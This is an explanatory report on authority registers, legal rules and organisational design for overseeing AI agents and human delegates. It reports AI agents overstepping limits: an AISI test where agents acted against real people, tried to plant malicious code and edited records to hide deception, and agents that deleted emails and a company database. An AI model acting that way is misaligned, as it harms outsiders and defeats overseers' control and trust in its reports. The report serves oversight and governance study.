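The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times in a simulated network, using seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools for the task, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full capabilities.

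In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
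| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent and the test conditions were unusual. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

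AISI had no authority over the outsiders concerned, so it could not have authorised these actions. That is true even though the agents arguably had no clear boundary to exceed, since AISI had not told them to leave real people alone or to use the internet only for downloading tools.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert led them to one run, and they then searched the records of all 122 to see what else had happened. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. Such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

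The decision to allow open internet access was also out of date. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It already used finer network controls in all its other tests.

### Concealed and unconcealed overstepping

All five delegates could do more than their principals intended. The two traders also falsified the records that their supervisors relied on, which is a large part of why each could overstep for about two and a half years. No one has reported that the inbox and PocketOS agents hid anything. They used access that they had or found, and did their damage before anyone could stop them.

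Concealment takes continual effort. Leeson had to keep asking London for money, and Kerviel had to keep replacing false trades before someone checked them. Both left traces in records they did not control, such as the Singapore exchange's figures for account 88888 and the finance department's copy of Kerviel's trades. To catch a delegate who is hiding something, an organisation needs records the delegate does not control and someone who will follow up a discrepancy without relying on the delegate's explanation.

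That would have done little for PocketOS. An accurate log would have helped the company work out what had happened, but only after the data was gone. When an agent acts in seconds, the organisation has to limit what the agent can do beforehand or make the system refuse the action. Both traders acted more slowly, so their employers had many chances to intervene before the losses became ruinous.

AI agents can also try to hide what they have done. Some of the agents in AISI's test deceived outsiders, and when someone challenged one of them, it edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. AISI could still establish what had happened because it had its own record of each run. An agent that could alter those records would present the same problem as Leeson, so no agent should control the only record of what it does.

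People and agents also overstep for different reasons. Both traders stood to gain from false results. Barings' managers proposed a $720,000 bonus for Leeson after a year in which he lost £185 million, and the inspectors thought that Kerviel could expect a larger bonus because his fraud raised his official earnings. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task, which fits Kolt's doubt that rewards and penalties would restrain an agent.

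### What an authority register would have changed

The table shows the likely effect of an authority register, both on its own and when connected to an enforcement point. These effects are judgements about what might have happened.

| Case | Register alone | Register connected to an enforcement point |
|---|---|---|
| Barings | Could have exposed the problem sooner by showing that nobody clearly supervised Leeson | Could have prevented most of the losses by removing his control of the back office |
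| Société Générale | Could have exposed the tolerated bets and the vacant post | Little difference to the main fraud, because the limit check relied on false trades |
| Inbox | No difference | Would have prevented the deletions by blocking them until Yue approved |
| PocketOS | Probably no difference | Would have prevented the deletion if Railway had limited the token to domains |
| AISI | Could have prompted a review of internet access | Could have prevented most of the actions by allowing only approved downloads |

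At Barings, recording the withdrawal of the four Leeson duties that the auditors identified in August 1994 would have been more useful than recording that he could not sell options. That rule already existed, so writing it down would have changed little. If Barings had removed his permissions when it withdrew the duties, someone else would have had to reconcile account 88888 with the exchange's figures. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses by the end of 1994.

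At Société Générale, a register could have forced Kerviel's manager to either record a limit for the tolerated bets or tell Kerviel to stop. It could also have shown that nobody held the manager's duties between January and April 2007. It would not have caught the fictitious trades, because the desk appeared to be within its recorded limit.

The inbox case is the easiest to prevent. Yue's instruction needed to be stored outside the agent's memory, where the mail service or a gateway would check it before deleting anything. Even without a register, read-only access would have prevented the deletions, and the agent could still have suggested which emails to delete.

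If PocketOS had listed the token in a register with the purpose "add and remove domains", the entry would have accurately recorded what the company intended, but the token would still have allowed its holder to delete the database. To find the mismatch, someone would have had to test what the token allowed or get a full list of its permissions from Railway. PocketOS could then have corrected it only if Railway offered a narrower token. Otherwise, the company would have had to keep the token out of the agent's reach.

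AISI knew that its agents had open internet access, so a record of that access would have been useful mainly if it stated the purpose, named someone responsible for the decision and set a date to review it. A new model could also have triggered a review, since AISI had accepted the risk based on what earlier models could do.

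## Court rulings and rules on missing authority

A register can show that a delegate acted without a grant of authority, but only a court can settle whether the action has legal effect. In private law, which covers contracts and compensation, an organisation often has to honour what a delegate did without authority. In public law, which covers the powers of the state, a decision by someone without authority may have no legal force, even if people have relied on it for decades.

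### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Actual authority is what the principal has given the delegate. It can be express, such as an entry in a schedule, or implied, because a person who runs an office may normally do what running it requires. An Otago cost-centre manager with a $75,000 limit has no actual authority to sign a $90,000 contract.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), the board of a property company let one director act as managing director without appointing him. He hired architects, and the company had to pay them. A supplier who deals with the Otago manager may be in a similar position if managers usually sign such contracts. The $75,000 limit applies between the manager and the university, but it gives the university little protection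 from a supplier who had no reason to know about it.

The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager claimed special approval for a three-year ship charter that the other side knew exceeded his usual powers. The company did not have to honour the charter, because the only evidence of approval was the manager's word. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's claim that it has authority to agree to a price should not be enough to commit a firm. But if a firm puts an agent in charge of negotiating with suppliers, the firm itself has arguably created the appearance of authority.

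Ratification is approval after the event. If someone with power to approve the $90,000 contract learns of it and accepts it, the law generally treats the contract as authorised from the start. Acceptance can be implied by conduct, such as keeping the equipment. However, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, requires the principal to know the material facts (section 4.06). A clerk who pays three invoices of $30,000 without knowing that they belong to one contract has probably not ratified it.

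Ratification can also hide a gap in authority, as the late approvals in New South Wales did, so the register should show the dates of both the contract and the approval.

When an organisation does not have to honour a deal, the outsider can usually sue the person who wrongly claimed to have authority. The outsider cannot sue an AI agent, which has no money and is not a legal person. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the outsider has to sue the people or companies behind it.

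### Statements and contracts made by software

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the refund.

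Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation: the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. It therefore did not have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare policy. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's real policy, but that did not protect the airline. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare.

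*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling that other courts need not follow. An employee represented Air Canada, which did not explain its main argument or submit the contract terms it relied on. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman calls the ruling an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools.

Software that makes contracts raises harder questions than software that gives information. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all American states have adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the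 programmer knew to decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake. It is less clear whose knowledge would matter if a language model had chosen the price. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls liability for harm to consumers a "wide open" question.

### Public decisions by the wrong person

Public bodies have only the powers the law gives them, and they cannot gain new ones by appearing to have them. If a statute reserves a decision for one office-holder and somebody else makes it, the decision is in principle void, as if it had never been made, but people usually go on obeying it until someone challenges it in court.

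In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company objected that a civil servant had ordered the requisition of its factory under a power that belonged to the commissioners, who were headed by a minister. The English Court of Appeal upheld the order because ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. Under the Carltona principle, a responsible official may normally exercise a minister's power in the minister's name. The official needs no written grant, so a missing entry in a department's register does not prove that a decision lacked authority.

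The UK Supreme Court considered the limits of the principle in *R v Adams* (2020). In July 1973, a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried to escape twice, and courts convicted him of both attempts in 1975. The law allowed detention "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism. A separate paragraph let junior ministers sign the order. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case himself.

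The court held that Whitelaw had to decide personally, for three reasons:

1. The law treated making the order and signing it as separate steps, and only the second could go to a junior minister.
2. The power was a grave one, since it allowed detention without trial for a potentially unlimited time.
3. Deciding personally would not have been an impossible burden. Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every such order himself.

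The order was therefore invalid, the detention unlawful and both convictions wrong. The court also doubted, without finally deciding, that judges should presume the Carltona principle applies unless a statute excludes it. The barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers suggests in *The Gerry Adams judgment* that the government may need to rethink its general assumption that officials can act for ministers.

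The gap stayed hidden for decades. The order carried a permitted signature, so an auditor who checked it against a list of authorised signatories would have passed it. In July 1974, before either conviction, a government lawyer advised that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered the case personally. Adams learned of this advice only in October 2009, after the government released it under a rule that opens files after 30 years. To reveal the gap earlier, the record would have had to state who made the decision as well as who signed the order.

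Parliament later tried to undo the result. In *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, Ekins supported an amendment to protect the Carltona principle and rule out compensation for people held under such orders. Sections 46 and 47 of the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 did both for the detention orders, but in 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared parts of those sections incompatible with human rights law.

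### A letter without a decision

In Adams's case, the wrong person made the decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the right person sent a letter announcing a decision they had not made.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. A tax officer, Celantano, typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter. Celantano did not read it before it went out. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later said that most of the interest was still due.

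All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them still ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

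Celantano had also misunderstood his own authority. He believed that a more senior officer had to approve any waiver above A$75,000, but he could have waived the full amount. He might have decided the request if he'd had a register to consult, though a register would not have corrected the letter, which he never read.

The third judge, Kerr, would have held the tax office to its letter. He thought the question was whether an authorised officer had done something that other people would understand as a decision. He warned that officials could otherwise disown a letter by saying they had meant something else. The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted this because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

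Kerr's worry applies strongly to AI agents. If an agency lets an agent answer requests that no official considers, the majority's test suggests the replies contain no decisions, even if every reply is correct. The two judges accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every issue. They also refused to consider whether the letter had created a contract, or whether fairness should stop the tax office from going back on it, because Pintarich had raised these arguments too late. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, says the case raises the question of whether the traditional rules still suit automated government.

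One solution is to authorize automated decisions by statute. Section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. In 2023, a royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had raised unlawful welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Australian government began consulting on one in late 2024.

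Other reforms concern people's ability to find out about automated decisions and challenge them. From 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant decisions without human involvement in more cases than before, but people must be able to learn of such a decision, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. These rules may help people learn that a program made a decision, but they don't require the organisation to record who gave the program that power.

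### What organisations must record or assign

Some rules require preparation before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act regulates certain AI systems directly, and Singapore has published guidance on agents. American and British rules on companies' internal controls apply whether a person or a program carries out a transaction.

| Rule | Main requirement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Yes |
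| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, and the organisation using it must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Yes |
| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) | Organisations should limit agents' access, allocate responsibility and decide which actions need human approval | No |
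| US Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b)(2) | Public companies must keep accurate records and have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation | Yes |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Managers must assess controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must do so too | Yes |
| UK Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | The board should declare whether the company's material controls were effective | Listed companies must comply or explain why not |

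Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties on high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations planning around these duties should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their systems.

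An agent that buys office supplies would normally fall outside the high-risk category. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 requires logs that help people spot risks and monitor the system, but it does not require each entry to identify a grant. A company could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to match an action to a delegation, the problem Mishra and Sharad described. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 12 also requires the logs to identify the people who checked the result.

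Article 26(2) better addresses decisions that nobody has the authority to make, because it requires the organisation to name an overseer. The overseer needs real authority, since under Article 14 that person should be able to override the system's output or stop the system. But someone who can stop a recruitment system may still have no right to decide whom to hire.

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act comes closest to requiring a link between actions and grants of authority. It covers both transactions and access to assets, which a company may permit only as management has authorised. If an agent split a laptop purchase to stay under its limit, as in the purchasing example, an American public company could not excuse a weak control by saying that software placed the orders. But the Act requires only the level of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs,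 and the annual assessment under Sarbanes-Oxley concentrates on weaknesses that could materially affect the accounts. The laptop purchase would not do so at a large company, and an agent that sends a customer's file to the wrong person may not affect the accounts at all.

### Whether someone is always liable

Officials in the Trump administration argue that existing liability law is a better safeguard than new rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

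Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes this as a refusal to treat AI agents as independent actors. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed to have lost control of a system, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

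That does not fit every case. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written safety rules, as Brinsa points out, although it used only access it could reach. Ferguson's position still makes sense as a statement about responsibility, because people chose the agent and stored the token where the agent could find it. But the experiments in which agents overstepped clear instructions contradict it as a description of what agents do.

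Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard", under which companies will need to log who authorised each task and with what permissions and limits. Such logs would help a company under investigation. But as Brinsa notes, no statute, rule or court ruling backs Ferguson's remarks, so a company that keeps poorer logs has not broken a logging rule.

There may also be cases where nobody is liable. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative. Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. According to Stanciuc, it is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business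 that used it would bear the blame.

Congress is considering ways to close these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they don't reasonably restrict what their models can hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers liable for the harm even if they had been careful.

Even perfect liability rules would mostly determine who pays for a loss after someone has found it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and had been refused a refund. If the chatbot had wrongly told customers that no reduced fare existed, many would have paid the full price without knowing they had a claim. No one can claim damages for overstepping that causes no loss, such as Kerviel's profitable trades in 2007.

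The best argument for relying on liability is that it changes behaviour before losses occur. A company that expects to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to restrict and monitor them, and its insurer may require it to. This should work fairly well for large, visible losses. But the expected cost of gaps that rarely come to light is small, and a company might even prefer not to keep detailed logs if it fears having to hand them over in a lawsuit. A duty to keep records avoids that problem because it applies whether or not anyone has suffered a loss.

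## Organisational design: who grants, who records and who reviews

A duty to keep records does not determine who should hold each decision right. Economists studied that question long before AI agents existed, mainly as a problem of knowledge, because the person with authority to decide is often not the one who knows enough to decide well.

### Putting decisions where the knowledge is

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) call knowledge "specific" if it is hard to pass on and "general" if it is easy. A price is general knowledge, while a machine operator's knowledge of one machine's quirks is specific. The operator could describe any single quirk in a minute, but nobody knows in advance which one will matter, so the manager would have to learn them all.

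An organisation can bring knowledge and authority together by moving either one. Moving authority down to the operator reduces mistakes made through ignorance but adds agency costs, which arise because people have aims of their own. These include the cost of controlling people and the losses that the controls fail to prevent. A decision is best made at the level where moving it further down would add as much in agency costs as it saved in mistakes. Jensen and Meckling point out that even there, an organisation will make some poor decisions through ignorance and some because people's aims differ from its own. An authority register is one of the controls, so on this view it is worth extending only while it prevents more loss than it costs to keep.

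New technology can move the best level for making a decision up or down. Jensen and Meckling cite Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters used computers to monitor its shops closely and send them instructions, sometimes hourly. The retailer J.C. Penney used closed-circuit television to show goods to its store managers, who could then choose their own stock. AI agents could do either, by summarising local conditions for head office or by giving local managers analysis that only head office used to have.

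### Formal and real authority

Someone can have the right to make a decision and still have little say in what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. If a finance director signs whatever the purchasing team proposes, the director has formal authority and the team has real authority.

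In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, they pick the project that suits them best. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, since choosing blindly would be worse. If both fail, no project goes ahead. The table assumes *e* is 0.9.

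| Who in effect decides | Probability | Attentive superior (*E* = 0.8) | Busy superior (*E* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | *E* | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Subordinate | (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Nobody | (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The subordinate decides four times as often under the busy superior, although the authority register would be the same in both cases. Decisions also go unmade four times as often.

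Suppose the superior's favourite project is worth £100,000 to the firm and the subordinate's favourite is worth £70,000 on average. The expected value is £92,600 with the attentive superior and £70,400 with the busy one, so the superior's attention is worthwhile if the time it takes costs the firm no more than £22,200.

These figures hold *e* fixed, but in the model *e* rises when *E* falls, because subordinates put more work into a proposal when they expect to get their way. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give its managers slightly more people than they can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded manager cannot stifle initiative. This argument probably does not apply to AI agents. If an agent works equally hard whether or not anyone overrules it, an overloaded supervisor loses control without getting more effort from the agent.

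Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's favourite project always does the superior some good, so accepting it unread makes sense. That assumption fails for Leeson's trades, which did Barings no good. They contrast their model with cases where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. An organisation can therefore enforce a spending limit strictly without discouraging anyone, and leave people free to choose within it.

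Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest finding out whom people try to win over in the organisation. If suppliers lobby the purchasing assistant instead of the director, the register probably lists the wrong person as having authority over purchases.

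### Rights on loan

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that nobody below the top of an organisation has formal authority, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision or take back the right to make it. Delegation then rests on an informal understanding that lasts only while both sides gain from keeping to it.

Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, allow for employees with an irrevocable contractual right to make a particular decision. Each account seems right for some posts, but most entries in a schedule like Otago's are closer to loans. The law limits how far a boss can recall them, since a firm may have to honour a contract its own buyer has already signed.

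Recalling authority can also open a gap. If a manager starts overruling a buyer's choices without amending the grant, the register still names the buyer. The buyer may stop deciding and wait for instructions, while the manager assumes the buyer is handling everything else. The manager should either amend the grant or record each reversal as an exception.

### One central register or many local ones

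A delegate's name, spending limit and end date are easy to send to a central register, but it is the people in Leeds who know whether their office still needs its ordering agent.

The main argument for a central register is that one search can find everything a person has granted or received. With separate registers, a manager could hold a £40,000 monthly limit in each of two departments without either knowing about the other. Separate copies also become inconsistent, as the Australian auditors found with schedules of delegation. But a central office that has to enter every change becomes a bottleneck, and its staff cannot tell whether a grant still makes sense.

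A central register is also useless if nobody consults it. In the University of Groningen master's thesis *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, Buiting (2026) studied how the IT and consulting company CGI governs its AI systems. Staff said that the company had councils, risk tools and guidelines, but that many colleagues did not know which tools existed or could not easily find them. People asked colleagues or searched internal chat channels instead.

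The best arrangement is probably one register in which local managers make and confirm their own entries. A group of companies that must keep several registers could at least use the same identifiers for people, agents and grants in all of them, so that one search covers them all. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries can scale when used to match tasks to agents across an open market, but recording the grants within one organisation is a much smaller job.

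### Narrow grants with escalation or broad grants with later review

A narrow grant requires the delegate to ask before doing anything unusual. This can prevent irreversible harm, but it moves decisions to people who know less about the case, and frequent requests cause approval fatigue. Jensen and Meckling add that rules set in advance exclude good actions along with bad ones, because the rule-makers lack local knowledge.

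A broad grant lets the delegate act without waiting for approval. Aghion and Tirole analyse a version they call "contingent delegation", in which the superior reviews the action later and can reverse it at a cost. The firm still avoids its most expensive mistakes, because the superior will reverse an action when the saving exceeds that cost. If cancelling an order costs £500, the manager will let it stand when a different order would have saved £200, but cancel it when the saving would have been £2,000.

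Reviewing an action afterwards works only if somebody can reverse it, and if reversing it is less of a burden than the harm it does. PocketOS had no way of its own to undo the deletion of its database, so a later review could not have helped. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant permission only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

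A single job often contains both kinds of task. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, uses the example of an agent that answers customers' questions about bills, and describes three levels of autonomy:

1. The agent drafts a reply, and an employee checks and sends it.
2. The agent sends a standard reply about an invoice itself, but only if the accounts match, the wording has approval and nothing suggests an exception such as fraud or hardship.
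3. The agent closes a narrow class of routine cases without asking, but may never waive a charge or change the terms.

Holmström treats each move to a higher level as a new decision about authority that needs its own evidence. Drafting replies well is weak evidence that an agent can recognise a hardship claim. The move is also easy to miss, because adding a one-click "send" button may look like a minor software improvement.

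Later review can leave people seeing only the rare hard cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that these people lose the practice they need to judge such cases, and suggest occasionally giving them routine tasks that an agent could have done. They also warn against adding a person to the process merely to take the blame. Such a person has formal authority and accountability but no real authority.

### Whether agents may redelegate

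An agent halfway through a task may know better than its principal what help it needs. Waiting for approval of every helper would remove much of the benefit of using agents, and banning helpers entirely can encourage shared logins.

An agent that can do a task may still be a poor judge of who else should do it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-permissions", which limit which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent that can edit a customer database, for example, might be allowed to give helpers only read access. If the agent cannot judge whether a helper is trustworthy, an outside verifier would have to approve the transfer.

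Supervision also weakens along a chain of delegation. If agent A recruits B and B recruits C, A may be unable to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. The signature proves who wrote the report, but A still has to trust B's ability to check C's work.

One proposal for long chains is to set "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Accepting liability means little for an agent with no money, so a company would have to cover its liabilities. Within a single firm, stopping to ask is the more useful option. A sensible default would let an agent recruit helpers of approved types, one level down and within its own budget, and require a new grant for anything more.

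### Whether the granter may also be the reviewer

The person who made a grant knows best what it meant. If a manager told an agent to "check with me about anything big", only the manager can say whether a £4,000 laptop order was big. In a five-person office there may also be nobody else to ask.

However, a manager who grants authority carelessly has a reason to overlook the results. Jensen and Meckling, drawing on work by Fama and Jensen, divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. Organisations commonly give proposing and carrying out to one party, and ratifying and monitoring to another. Leeson's control of his own back office broke this separation. A manager who sets up an agent, gives it authority and is the only person to examine its log would break it too.

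Adding reviewers does not always improve oversight. Aghion and Tirole show that when several owners share a project's profit, each has less reason to investigate it, and total checking can fall. More owners help if each can check only a little before the effort becomes too great. Similarly, two managers who both sign a payment may each rely on the other to have read it.

Giving the two reviewers different questions avoids much of this. The granter can say whether an action was what they meant to authorise. Someone outside the granter's team can check whether the granter had the authority to give, whether the grant was in force, and whether the granter's answers about a random sample of actions are plausible. A small office could ask its accountant or a board member to do this outside check twice a year.

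### Who holds the decisions that no grant covers

According to Jensen and Meckling, all decision rights in a modern company belong in principle to the board and the chief executive's office, which share them out. A decision that the schedule does not mention therefore remains with the board and the chief executive's office, even without a catch-all clause.

But the people at the top often know least about such a case. A vice-chancellor who had to settle every unlisted consultancy contract would soon become the busy superior in the table, approving whatever came up. Letting the nearest manager decide is fast and leaves the decision to someone who knows more about the case, but it rewards people for finding gaps in the schedule. A manager who settles one unlisted contract will probably assume a right to settle the next.

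A better rule is for the organisation to name one person, such as the company secretary or a university's registrar, who must assign any unlisted decision to a suitable holder within a fixed time, perhaps two working days. That person does not make the decision, so they need to know who understands consultancy pricing, for example, but need not understand it themselves. Until the decision is assigned, an agent should by default stop and report the case, while a hospital or a power company would need an emergency rule that allows a named person on duty to act. The organisation records each assignment in the register and adds a line to the schedule if the same kind of case comes up three times.

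The person who assigns decisions should also get an alert if the deadline for a recurring one, such as renewing insurance, passes without action.

### Routine events that open gaps

A schedule that was complete in January can have gaps by June even if nobody made a mistake in it. Four ordinary events cause many of these gaps.

| Event | Gap it can open | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves | Agents keep acting for the leaver, or nobody takes over the leaver's decisions | The personnel system sends the leaving date to the register, and a manager ends or reassigns every grant the person made or held |
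| Restructuring | A post disappears while the schedule still names it, or two new posts inherit the same right | Someone matches every old decision right to one new holder before the change takes effect |
| Temporary cover | The deputy has no grant, or keeps it after the absence | The manager makes a dated grant that ends by itself |
| New software function | An agent can do something that nobody considered when making the grant | The function stays off until the holder of the relevant right approves it |

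Reviewing a leaver's grants is harder than closing their account. The manager has to go through the grants one by one, because some agents should stop and others should pass to a successor. The successor should make a new grant for each agent that continues. Otherwise, the successor becomes responsible for limits that someone else chose, perhaps for a purpose that no longer exists.

A restructuring can lose a delegated right even when the old and new schedules of authority each look complete. Suppose a firm merges its Leeds and York offices and abolishes the York manager's post. If only York had an arrangement for emergency repairs, the Leeds manager's job description will not mention it. Comparing the old and new schedules line by line would reveal the missing arrangement and show whether the Leeds manager now has one monthly budget or two.

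Temporary cover can remove a check unintentionally. A deputy who normally submits claims to a manager can also approve them while covering for that manager. When Kerviel's manager left Société Générale and the post stayed empty, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main account. The grant of temporary authority should therefore name a third person to approve the deputy's own requests.

Software changes are the hardest to catch because they may arrive overnight from a supplier. Buiting distinguishes changes that leave an agent within its existing authority from changes that expand what it can effectively do. A faster model might fall within existing authority, while access to a payment tool clearly expands what the agent can do. Holmström would require someone to reapprove an agent's authority after an incident, after a change to company policy or to the agent's model, instructions or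 connections, and when staff start overriding it more or less often. Comparing the agent's permissions before and after each update would catch new tools, but a fresh test is needed to catch a model that has learned to do more with the tools it already had.

None of these procedures works if nobody reports the event, so a firm can also compare three lists every month: current staff, active permissions and grants in force. A permission without a grant, or a grant to somebody no longer on the staff list, shows that a procedure failed.

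### A design from Groningen and one from Google DeepMind

Buiting interviewed 13 practitioners at CGI in 11 sessions and identified five problems. An agent's authority was often implicit in how engineers configured a system. Changes to that authority did not reliably lead to a review, and nobody had clear criteria for telling a routine change from an expansion. There was no regular process for renewing the authority, and responsibility for it was spread over many people. One participant described the human role as "standing outside watching the loop".

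Under the proposed remedy, the organisation first sets the outer limits of what it could delegate to a system. Within those limits, it sorts the system's actions into those it permits, those that need escalation and those it prohibits. It then specifies how to monitor the system and enforce the limits, and sets the conditions for a later review. A versioned record preserves each decision and the reasons for it. If the organisation cannot monitor an action properly, it has to narrow the grant. This rule is the most useful part of the design because it stops people from granting authority first and hoping to add monitoring later.

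Buiting tested the design in three limited ways:

- It was partly applied to a proposed system of four agents for handling documentation. The system's designer added controls for review and for undoing changes after seeing an early outline, and Buiting then worked out limits for each agent.
- Six consultants filled in a questionnaire. On a scale of one to five, they rated their familiarity with such systems at 4.8 on average, but the readiness of current processes at 2.7 and the clarity of accountability for unapproved decisions at 2.8. Three took part in a discussion.
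- Buiting looked for nine functions that the design needs around it. CGI had six in part and lacked three, which were specifying an agent's authority, monitoring it in operation and approving it.

CGI had people who could have done the three missing jobs, but had not made anyone responsible for them, so nobody clearly had the authority to decide what an agent may do. This is the most interesting result, though it comes from one company. Buiting acknowledges that the themes used to analyse the interviews partly shaped the five problems found. Nobody used the full design in live work, so its effect on unnoticed gaps is unknown.

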